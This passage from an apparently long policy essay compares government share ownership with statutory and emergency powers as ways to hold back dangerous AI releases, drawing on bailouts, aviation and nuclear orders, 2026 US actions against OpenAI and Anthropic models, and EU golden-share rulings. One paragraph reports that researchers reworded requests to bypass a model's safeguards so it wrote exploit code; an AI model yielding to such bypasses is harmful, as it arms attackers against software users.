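The main lawsuit over the AIG rescue shows how limited court review could be. AIG's former chief executive, through his company Starr, argued that the government had no legal power to demand AIG's shares. In 2015 the trial judge agreed, but awarded nothing because AIG would have collapsed without the rescue. In 2017 an appeals court set aside the finding of illegality because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to join the case. Nearly nine years after the deal, no ruling on its legality remained in force.

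The crisis still suggests that a government can hold large stakes temporarily without doing obvious damage. Davidoff judges the losses small compared with the economic harm the rescues prevented, and the government did sell its shares. But he adds that the market recovered before anyone had tested the limits of informal control. Strada finds fewer safeguards in the Intel deal, which was not a response to an emergency, had no authorizing statute in his view, and set no date for selling the shares.

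### One President as owner and regulator

One of Kahan and Rock's themes is how ownership influence displaces regulatory structures. When officials can ask a company for something as its owner, they have less reason to use a statute that gives other people a say.

The rescue of GMAC, the car-loan company, shows how the government's roles as owner and regulator can mix. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, ordered GMAC's banking subsidiary to lower the interest it paid depositors, and opposed putting more government money into the company. GMAC planned to move the subsidiary under the Federal Reserve's supervision. According to Verret, the Treasury, which was financing GMAC, negotiated a settlement in which GMAC dropped the move and the FDIC dropped its objection. The Treasury then put in another $7.5 billion, the FDIC guaranteed another $7.4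 billion of debt, and the Federal Reserve waived a rule against moving capital between a bank and its parent. GMAC's competitors had no part in negotiating the settlement, though it may have been sensible.

The FDIC at least had its own position to bargain from. Strada, writing in late 2025, argues that this protection is disappearing. He describes a government that owns shares as a regulator, an investor and a political actor at once. An investor wants the share price to rise, a regulator may have to do something that lowers it, and an elected official wants credit for a good deal. In earlier rescues, agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission stood partly outside this conflict because the President could not dismiss their leaders over a disagreement. Strada expected the Supreme Court to remove that limit on dismissal for most such agencies.

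He asks what would happen if Intel wanted to merge with a rival chipmaker. The Federal Trade Commission might think the merger would harm competition, while a President proud of the Intel investment might want it to go ahead. In the past, the commission's chairman could have ignored a call from the President. Now the President could threaten to fire him. The President could put similar pressure on the officials who approve Intel's wireless products or hear its workers' complaints.

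In AI, these roles could be combined at an even lower level. The Commerce Department already holds the Intel shares, tests AI models and administers export controls. If it also held shares in a developer, one cabinet secretary would supervise the investment, the tests and the export controls, which are a powerful means of punishing the company. This could happen without any independent agency losing its protection.

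Suppose the department held 5% of one developer and nothing in its closest rival, and both had models with equally worrying test results. If the department issued a public order, with reasons, against only the rival, people would ask why officials had spared the other company. If officials instead called both companies privately to ask for a delay, and pressed only the rival, outsiders would never learn that there were two similar cases.

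Strada's examples are hypothetical, and he acknowledges that presidents could already direct the Justice Department and most cabinet departments. A President does not need shares in a company to favour it. Shares add a motive, as in Strada's example of the chemical company.

### How regulators treat facilities that governments own

In a 1977 essay, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that large-scale public enterprise and widespread regulation might be incompatible, because public bodies have political allies who can win them exemptions. The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that lost repeatedly to regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

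Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this idea by comparing publicly and privately owned facilities that provide similar services. They followed about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for factors including a facility's size, past violations, state, and local income.

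They expected public facilities to break the rules more often because managers have to win political support before they can raise money for repairs. They also expected regulators to be reluctant to punish public facilities, because a fine takes money from the public the regulator serves and a public body is more likely to get a penalty overturned by the courts or the legislature.

| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
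|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | About 1 percentage point more likely, or 9% above the average rate | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violation | About 1 percentage point more likely, or 20% above the average rate | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 0.02 more a year, or 14% | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 0.18 more a year, or 29% | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
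| Fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement against a water utility | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public facilities complied less often in all four comparisons, but the evidence of lenient enforcement comes almost entirely from fines. The differences in air compliance are small in absolute terms, and they were no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warns against treating the results as a simple case for privatization, which can cause other problems, such as a loss of accountability.

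The results apply only loosely to an AI developer partly owned by the government. Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while federal and state officials enforced the rules, so the owner and the regulator usually had different bosses. If one President directed both, regulators might be even more reluctant to impose penalties. But a developer with a 10% government stake would still compete for customers and could pay a fine out of its profits, so it would have more reason to comply than a city water company. The study gives modest reason to worry that regulators will penalize a partly public developer less readily than a private one.

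### Consent, elections and company law

A defender of ownership-based safety control could answer that an owner doesn't owe a hearing to a company that took its money. Private investors often negotiate vetoes and use them without holding hearings. If OpenAI sold the government a share that came with a right to stop releases, it would have agreed to let the government stop them.

This answers the company's complaint well when the bargain was voluntary, but less well when the government used its other powers to obtain consent. U.S. Steel and its Japanese buyer accepted the golden share because the President could otherwise have blocked their deal. Strada notes that the Intel deal followed Trump's call for the company's chief executive to resign. Leaving the arrangement can be difficult too. Verret describes how the government refused when Bank of America tried to repay part of its rescue money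 in the summer of 2009. Under the Sanders bill, developers would hand over their shares as a tax, without consenting at all.

A company's consent can also waive only its own right to a hearing, not the claims of a hospital that needs to know about a dangerous model or of a rival that wants equal treatment. Consent therefore weakens the case for holding a prior hearing but not for giving public notice and reasons.

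Another reply is that an elected government needs no further accountability because, on Kagan's theory, voters can punish a President who misuses the public's shares. The bailouts show that elected control may instead benefit local interests. After a bankruptcy court cancelled GM's contract with a palladium mine in Montana, GM found a cheaper supplier abroad. Verret reports that Montana's members of Congress pressed GM to restore the contract. Car dealers closed in the bankruptcy also used their influence in Congress to press GM to take them back. These politicians were answering to their voters, but most Americans, who were paying for the rescue, had no practical way to object.

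A hold on an AI model could attract the same attention if it threatened jobs at a data centre in an important state. Elections would be a better check on a hold that the President announced and defended in public, but the government does not have to give notice or reasons for an ownership act.

Defenders can also point to company law, but its duties would hardly affect a government with a 5% or 10% stake. Controlling shareholders must treat the others fairly and directors must serve the company, while a shareholder without control can usually vote as it likes.

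Company law is a poor substitute for administrative duties because it mainly gives a hearing to shareholders, who gain from a model's release. Suppose the government used a majority stake to hold back a model that would have earned $2 billion. The other shareholders could sue, claiming that it had sacrificed their profits. The people whom the model might have harmed would have no standing in the case, and neither would users who needed it.

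Even the shareholders' protection is doubtful. Kahan and Rock found that when the federal government is in control, Delaware's restrictions on controlling shareholders are "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" by federal law. They also examined ways of limiting political interference, including nonvoting shares, independent directors and separate management companies, and concluded that none gives the other shareholders robust protection. They argue that the government should either develop new forms of accountability or sell its shares quickly.

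A government can also change the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* uses the history of state shareholding in the United States, Brazil, China and Europe to argue that a state's conflicting interests as shareholder and regulator can affect company law. The danger is smaller in the United States, where Delaware writes the law for most large companies and the federal government holds the shares. But Congress can override Delaware law, and the Sanders bill would do so by protecting directors who put public goals ahead of profit.

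## Fast action without ownership: emergency powers and informal pressure

Some regulators can act within a day and hear objections afterwards. They differ both from the regulator that supporters of ownership-based safety control use as a comparison, which takes four years to write a rule, and from the one critics use, which gives notice, hears objections and explains itself before it acts. Officials with no legal power over a company can also ask, threaten or offer favours. In June 2026 the US government took one leading AI model off the market and delayed another, although it owned no shares in either developer.

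### Acting first and hearing objections later

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the usual proposal and comment period if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish that finding with the rule, along with a brief explanation. Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used an interim final rule to control exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. It published its reasons with the rule and gave companies 120 days to comment. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

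*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat laws that restrict dangerous AI, finds that judges interpret the good-cause exception, which lets agencies skip public comment, narrowly. The threat does not have to be new, however. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a rule that let officials revoke the certificates of pilots they considered security threats, although the government had issued the rule 16 months after the attacks of September 2001. In 2022, though, a judge threw out the federal mask mandate for public transport, partly because the health agency had not justified skipping public comment.

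Agencies that issue a rule first and ask for comments afterward do not always respond to those comments. In a 2012 report, GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without proposing them first. The agencies asked for comments on 77 of these rules but never responded to the comments on 26 of those 77.

For AI, the good cause exception would matter most if testers found a danger common to every frontier model, because one rule can bind all developers. An order to a single company needs little advance procedure anyway. But the exception only shortens the procedure for using a power Congress has already granted, and no federal statute lets an agency decide which AI models may go on sale.

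### Grounding aircraft and shutting reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles aircraft defects through airworthiness directives, binding rules on what operators must inspect or repair before a certain type of aircraft flies again. Most directives go through notice and comment. If a defect is too dangerous to wait for that process, the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the operators, who must obey it as soon as it arrives.

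On Friday 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft the next day. In a directive of a few pages, it described the accident, found that other aircraft of the same design probably had the same defect, named its legal authority and prohibited flights until operators completed an approved inspection. Airlines could have challenged the directive immediately in a federal court of appeals. The FAA later published it in the Federal Register and invited comments. The aircraft began flying again about three weeks after the accident.

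Operators had notice, reasons and access to a court by that Saturday, and only the fourth administrative duty, participation, had to wait. If officials in the weekend case had a power like the FAA's, they could therefore meet most of the critics' demands.

An emergency power doesn't help if officials hesitate to use it. After a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second fatal crash of the model in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. A government with shares in Boeing would also have had a financial reason to hesitate.

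The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, can make an order effective immediately when public health or safety requires it. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about a week after hearing that operators were sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for two years. Under the commission's present rules, such an order must state the facts behind it, and the company can demand a hearing. The company can also ask for a quick ruling on suspending the order until the hearing, by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", so an order could be suspended at first and still be upheld later.

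### A British law in one day

A legislature can also create a missing power quickly. In spring 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in northern England and had stopped ordering enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace that goes cold may never work again, so ministers had days to act. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law the same day.

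The act lets a minister direct how a steel company in England uses its plant, if the plant is at risk of closing and the minister thinks the public interest requires it to keep running. Officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Jingye still owned all its shares the next day but could no longer decide whether to keep the furnaces running.

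Members debated the bill for a few hours and took no evidence from the company, so the act passed with little procedure. Ministers' directions under it remain open to challenge in court, and the act provides for compensation.

Congress can move as fast when it wants to. In March 2005 it passed a law about the medical care of a single patient, Terri Schiavo, over a weekend, and President Bush signed it early that Monday. But a cooling furnace is easier to explain than a test result that few people can interpret. To get a law about an AI model passed over a weekend, officials would have to persuade majorities in both chambers that the model was dangerous while its developer told them it wasn't.

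### The June order and the delay of GPT-5.6

The US government had no emergency statute for AI when models with serious hacking abilities appeared in the spring of 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, after classified tests of their hacking ability.

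The order cites the President's authority under the Constitution and laws but names no statute. It explains its purpose but disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (official approval before release), and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could stay out of the framework without breaking any law, and a hospital could not use the order to sue officials who ignored a bad test result.

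The companies had helped to weaken even this. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing. Trump signed a version 12 days later. Companies can also put informal pressure on governments, and the public usually learns as little about it as about government pressure on companies.

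Before the end of June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI postponed the full public launch but said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

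No account of this request mentions a statute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against releasing the model without prior approval. If so, Lutnick privately demanded the prior approval that the President's order had publicly disclaimed a few weeks earlier.

A developer in OpenAI's position has little to challenge in court. A request is not an agency order, so a judge has no decision to set aside under the APA. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not use threats to make others suppress speech, but a company relying on that case would have to prove the threat. It would also have to be willing to sue, and OpenAI may have had reasons not to. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and the news that it had discussed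 giving the government a 5% stake came six days after the delay.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government was more forceful with Anthropic. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

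After officials learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

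These export controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the controls took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this explanation, and no account contradicts it. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

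The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but none had covered all foreigners everywhere. The wording of the June 30 letter fits this theory. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that a licence was "no longer required".

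If the theory is right, Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The 2018 act exempts its functions from the APA's rules on rulemaking and court review, so the company could not have asked a judge to cancel the order as arbitrary. It could have appealed to a senior Commerce official, or argued in court that the order went beyond the act or violated the Constitution, but it chose to comply and negotiate.

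Outsiders still cannot tell whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also says that Commerce Department testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is defending its own product, but the government has published nothing to rebut these claims.

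Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. A technique for getting around safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The controls worked as a safety hold because Anthropic's software could not check users' nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept full access. The controls might have achieved much less against a developer that sold only to verified American businesses.

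The table sets the three interventions of 2026 beside the emergency orders in aviation and nuclear power.

| Action | Legal basis | Time taken | Reasons published | Route to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX 9 (2024) | Aviation safety statute | One day from the accident | Yes, in the directive | Federal court of appeals |
| Peach Bottom shutdown (1987) | The plant's licence and nuclear safety statute | About a week from the first report | Yes, in the order | Hearing, then court |
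| Executive order on AI (June 2026) | President's general authority | 12 days from the cancelled signing | Yes, for the policy as a whole | None, but it binds no developer |
| Request about GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | None known | Not public | No | Very difficult without a formal order |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Probably the 2018 export control act | Three days from release | No | Appeal within the department; limited claims in court |

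### Criticism and defence of the export controls

Some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the company had refused Pentagon contract terms allowing "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, a question that a short written explanation might have settled.

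The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took up the case in the autumn after the Pentagon's Emil Michael threatened uncooperative companies with more export controls. It argues that the executive can take a model off the market without meeting any set threshold or publishing its reasoning, and that companies cannot appeal. A president could therefore use the power against a company whose products he considered "too woke". Cato also sees Michael's remark as possible jawboning, in which officials use threats to get agreements that look voluntary.

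Cato is right about the missing threshold, but it exaggerates when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts at all, since constitutional claims remain possible. Michael's threat also makes a company's attitude matter more than the danger of its model, and a developer could build a safe model and still fail to cooperate.

The government defends the controls by pointing to the outcome. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said, according to Fortune (2026), that in two weeks officials had kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The company trained a new safeguard that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks,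 report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its later models, and the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus defended the government, saying that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect officials to believe it. His point helps explain why officials acted quickly on the Friday, but not why they stayed silent afterwards. By 30 June Anthropic had publicly described the technique and blocked it, so a summary of the government's reasons would have given attackers little help.

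Supporters of ownership can't claim that only shares provide speed. The Commerce Department acted within three days of the release, faster than Washington had reacted at Granite City, even though it already held a golden share then. Under the export control act, a company can lose its main product for weeks with about as much explanation as a shareholder gives for a vote, so critics of ownership can't assume, as they often do, that an official who acts as a regulator will owe the four duties.

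### The legal weak points of a licence

Anthropic said in June that the government should instead be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A licensing law could provide such a process. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous AI, examine how opponents would challenge it in court.

The weakest point is currently legal authority. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2022 it used the doctrine to strike down a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has clear authority to license AI models. President Biden based part of his 2023 AI order on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies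 for defence, so it is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. Mark and Scher wrote nine months before the Fable 5 order, but the order does little to refute them because it depended on the users' nationality and nobody tested it in court.

Free speech is a harder problem. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required an export licence for his encryption program, and judges agreed that its source code was speech, though their ruling never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write, and probably the text people produce with a model. They don't expect protection for the weights, which no human reads.

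If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a restraint on speech before publication, and the law must meet four conditions:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The June order to Anthropic would have done badly on this test because it set no public standard, fell outside ordinary court review, and in practice required the company to satisfy the government. Only the decision to lift the controls was reasonably quick. So if a court ever applied the First Amendment to an AI model, companies might gain the protections that the export control act leaves out.

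A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon examines the content of its answers, and courts are strictest about rules based on content. Mark and Scher still think such a test could survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid peace activists from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. The comparison is reasonable for weapons but, as Mark and Scher accept, weaker for the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, which judges may find too speculative.

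Due process is less of an obstacle, and it is easier to satisfy when officials stop a model early. Officials must normally offer a hearing before they revoke a licence, because the company that holds it has a claim to keep it. A company still waiting for approval has a weaker claim, so Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed. In a real emergency officials can act before the hearing, as the Supreme Court held in 1908 in a case about Chicago's seizure of spoiled food from a cold-storage company. In the weekend case the model is not yet on sale, so a hold on the Friday would be easier to defend than a recall on the Tuesday.

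A company could also complain of unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of one owner's land before connecting her to the water supply, but had asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue because she claimed the difference had no rational basis. Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same weakness and faced no controls. Such claims rarely succeed, but Mark and Scher advise regulators to prepare for them by recording the evidence behind each refusal.

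They recommend that Congress exempt licensing from notice-and-comment rulemaking and White House review so that it can keep pace with AI development. This would remove most public participation in setting the standards, but companies would keep the right to be given reasons and to go to court, which are the safeguards that matter most when officials stop a single model.

### What shares would add

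Without a licensing law, officials in the weekend case could ask the company to wait or send it an export control letter. The letter might well work if the model was going on sale worldwide, but it would be less useful against a model sold only to verified American customers or a training run staffed entirely by US citizens. A golden share whose terms covered training and releases would apply in both cases. It would also bind a developer that was prepared to refuse a request, because managers who went ahead without the government's consent would breach the company's charter.

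A golden share also has procedural advantages over a phone call. The charter is public, so anyone can read which decisions need consent and who gives it, whereas nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows exactly what officials asked for in June. But officials with a veto could still use phone calls and export controls whenever they wanted something the charter didn't cover.

Even if the company consented, a veto with no standards might face the same First Amendment objection as a licence with no standards, because courts don't usually let the government avoid the Amendment by paying for consent.

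An ordinary 5% stake would have added nothing to Lutnick's warning in June, and even that stake would probably need an act of Congress. Ownership is therefore most useful if Congress won't legislate on safety, the government can obtain a veto under its existing powers, and the developer is willing to grant one.

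## Government vetoes and directions with legal duties attached

Governments that act as owners sometimes still have administrative duties. Since 2002, European judges have accepted a golden share only if the government's use of it follows something close to a regulator's procedure. Britain and New Zealand wrote procedures into the statutes under which ministers direct state-owned companies. These cases concern pipelines, coal and electricity, but they show how officials behave when using a formal power brings legal duties and speaking privately to a company does not.

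### The Belgian gas pipelines

Belgium created two golden shares in 1994 while it was selling the state's investment company. One was in the pipeline company SNTC and the other in the gas supplier Distrigaz. Royal decrees gave the energy minister special rights over both companies, which the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) sets out in detail. Suppose SNTC wanted to sell a pipeline:

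1. The company had to notify the minister beforehand. It also had to do so if it wanted to pledge a pipeline as security or change its use.
2. The minister had 21 days from the notice to oppose the sale, and could do so only on the ground that it harmed the national interest in energy.
3. A minister who opposed the sale had to give a formal statement of the reasons, in fact and in law.
4. The company could ask the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court, to suspend or annul the decision.

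If the minister missed the deadline, the sale went ahead. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, silence from the government blocks the company.

A second procedure covered decisions of the board. The minister could appoint two government representatives, who sat with the directors but did not vote. If they thought a decision contradicted the country's energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision at once, and it became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days of the request.

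A golden share with this second procedure would be fast enough for the weekend case if the company's board had to approve releases. If the board approved Monday's release on the Friday and a representative objected that evening, the company would have to wait, and the minister would have until the Wednesday twelve days later to decide. The 21-day procedure might fail, because Belgium told the Court that a notice did not suspend the sale. Nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them, whereas a judge may be able to undo the sale of a pipeline.

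The European Commission sued Belgium in December 1999. It argued that the vetoes conflicted with EU law on the free movement of capital because they discouraged investors from other member states, and that the grounds for using them were too vague. It also argued that lawsuits in Belgium took too long and cost too much, and that long-term planning or a licensing system would protect gas supplies better.

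The judges sided with Belgium. They agreed that the vetoes restricted investment but found them justified, for these reasons:

- the company could act without prior approval, and the minister had to take the initiative to stop it;
- the minister had to meet strict deadlines;
- the power covered only strategic assets and management decisions about them;
- the minister could intervene only if energy policy was under threat, had to give reasons, and could be taken to court.

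The judges were not certain that the Commission's alternatives, planning or licensing alone, would allow "a rapid reaction in any particular situation". They also thought that precise rules for the whole industry would restrict companies more than a veto limited to specific cases. Supporters of ownership-based safety control make much the same argument about speed and flexibility. The judges accepted it for a veto that was subject to deadlines, a duty to give reasons, and review.

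Their finding on reasons and review rested on little evidence, however. Belgium said in its pleadings and at the hearing that ministers had to give reasons and that their decisions were open to review, and the Commission did not contradict it. The procedure was also untested, since Belgium had told the Commission in September 1998 that it had never used the rights. The case shows that a golden share can formally carry administrative duties, but it offers little evidence of how a minister would perform them in a crisis.

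The Belgian state still holds one golden share in Fluxys Belgium, which now runs the gas network, according to Fluxys' *Information for investors and shareholders*. The share gives the state special rights over sales of strategic infrastructure. Two federal representatives attend board meetings in an advisory capacity, and the Belgian cabinet made new appointments to these seats in October 2025 (*Benoeming van de regeringscommissarissen bij Elia en Fluxys*, news.belgium.be, 2025).

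### Why the French share failed on the same day

On 4 June 2002, the day of the Belgian judgment, the same judges ruled against France in *Commission v France* (2002). France had held a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine since 1993. Investors needed the economy minister's approval to acquire more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's capital or votes. The government could also oppose the sale of Elf's majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo.

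Like Belgium, France said it needed to secure energy supplies in a crisis, and the judges accepted this aim as legitimate. But the only limit on the minister's power to approve investors was a general reference to protecting the national interest. Investors had "no indication whatever" of the specific circumstances in which the minister would grant or refuse approval, so they couldn't know their rights.

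The French minister's power to oppose sales failed for the same reason. The judges found that nothing limited the minister's discretion over who could own the subsidiaries' assets. As in Belgium, the power applied only after the company had decided to sell, so this timing alone does not explain why Belgium won.

The two decrees are more alike in wording than the results suggest. Belgium's referred to the "national interest in the energy sector" and France's to the national interest in general. But Belgium's minister also had to meet deadlines, act within a stated energy policy and give reasons, all of which a judge could check. In February 1999 France had offered to require approval only where a purchase might disrupt the country's petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate, and the judges ruled on the existing decree, so it is uncertain whether the narrower version would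 have passed.

The two judgments together give a test for a government's special powers over a company:

- The power must answer a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.
- Officials must decide by objective, non-discriminatory criteria that the companies know in advance.
- The power must go no further than necessary, and officials may demand approval beforehand only if a check afterwards would not be enough.
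- The people affected must be able to go to court.

An AI golden share that let officials refuse a release "in the national interest" would resemble the French decree. One that let them refuse a release only when tests showed that the model could attack power grids or hospitals would be much closer to the Belgian one. But such narrow criteria would keep officials from using the veto against a danger nobody had listed, which is one attraction of having a veto. Belgium dealt with this by naming the interest at stake, energy supply, and leaving open how a decision might threaten it.

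The test derives from the free movement of capital, so it mainly protects investors. It doesn't require participation, such as a minister hearing gas customers before deciding.

### Which golden shares survived

The Court of Justice of the European Union rarely let governments keep their golden shares, though counts of the cases differ. Werner's conference paper *Why is the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted* (2015) counts 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013, with governments keeping their arrangements in only two. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the corporate governance research network ECGI, gives the same count and reports that both arrangements passed the proportionality test, but in Werner's fuller account only Belgium's did. *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen* (2014) counts 15 cases and one justified arrangement.

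The other measure to survive was Germany's Volkswagen Law of 1960, which involved no special share. It let the government appoint two members of the company's supervisory board and capped each shareholder's votes at 20% of the total. It also required an 80% majority for important decisions, where German company law usually requires 75%. The state of Lower Saxony, with almost 21% of the shares, could therefore block those decisions alone.

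In 2007 the judges ruled against the appointment right and the combination of the voting cap with the 80% rule, partly because the state might use its position to pursue general interests that conflicted with the company's economic interests. A government that used shares to stop a profitable but dangerous release would be doing this, and would need a strong justification.

Germany removed the appointment right and the voting cap but kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the court had earlier found the rule unlawful only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony can still block Volkswagen's major decisions as an ordinary shareholder and, unlike Belgium's minister, does not have to meet deadlines or give reasons. A government could avoid most of the European duties by buying enough ordinary voting shares, though their votes would rarely decide when a company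 releases a product.

Werner also argues that governments that gave up their golden shares with little resistance usually did so because they had another way to protect the same interest.

| Arrangement | Other protection | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| France: golden share in Elf-Aquitaine | Merger into a larger French company; screening of foreign investment in energy | Gave it up soon after the 2002 ruling |
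| Britain: golden share in the airport company BAA | Price limits set by the aviation regulator; public control of permission for new runways | Gave it up in 2003 |
| Britain: golden shares in water and electricity companies | Regulators for each industry | Gave them up |
| Germany: Volkswagen Law | None comparable | Kept the 80% rule and went back to court |
| Italy: special powers in privatized companies | None comparable | Resisted for years |

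Werner (2017), the published version of this research, finds that such protection mattered more than domestic pressure or legal uncertainty. The evidence comes from case studies of a few countries, so it can't show how strong the effect is. It also doesn't show that a regulator can do everything a golden share can. At BAA, for example, the golden share controlled who could buy the company, while the regulator controlled what the company could charge.

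Golden shares hindered takeovers. ECGI cites a 2005 study of Britain's twelve regional electricity companies by the consultancy Oxera. Golden shares had limited any one investor to 15% of the votes in each company. Within two years of the shares' expiry, buyers had acquired all but one of the companies.

The United States has no AI regulator, so if its government obtained a veto over releases, it would be more like Germany or Italy than Britain. It would probably want to keep the veto until Congress created an alternative. If Congress acted first, officials might see little need for shares.

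The French government had already used its share to get the merger it wanted when the judges ruled in 2002. In 1999 falling oil prices had weakened Elf, and rumours spread that Shell might bid for it. The government wanted Elf to merge with its French rival TotalFina, but Elf's managers resisted. According to Werner, the government declared that it would use the golden share to stop Elf from seeking help abroad, and in September the managers agreed to the merger. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, finance minister at the time, later said that the ruling was "no longer dangerous for us". Because the government only threatened a veto, Elf had no formal refusal to challenge.

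### Directions to Britain's nationalised industries

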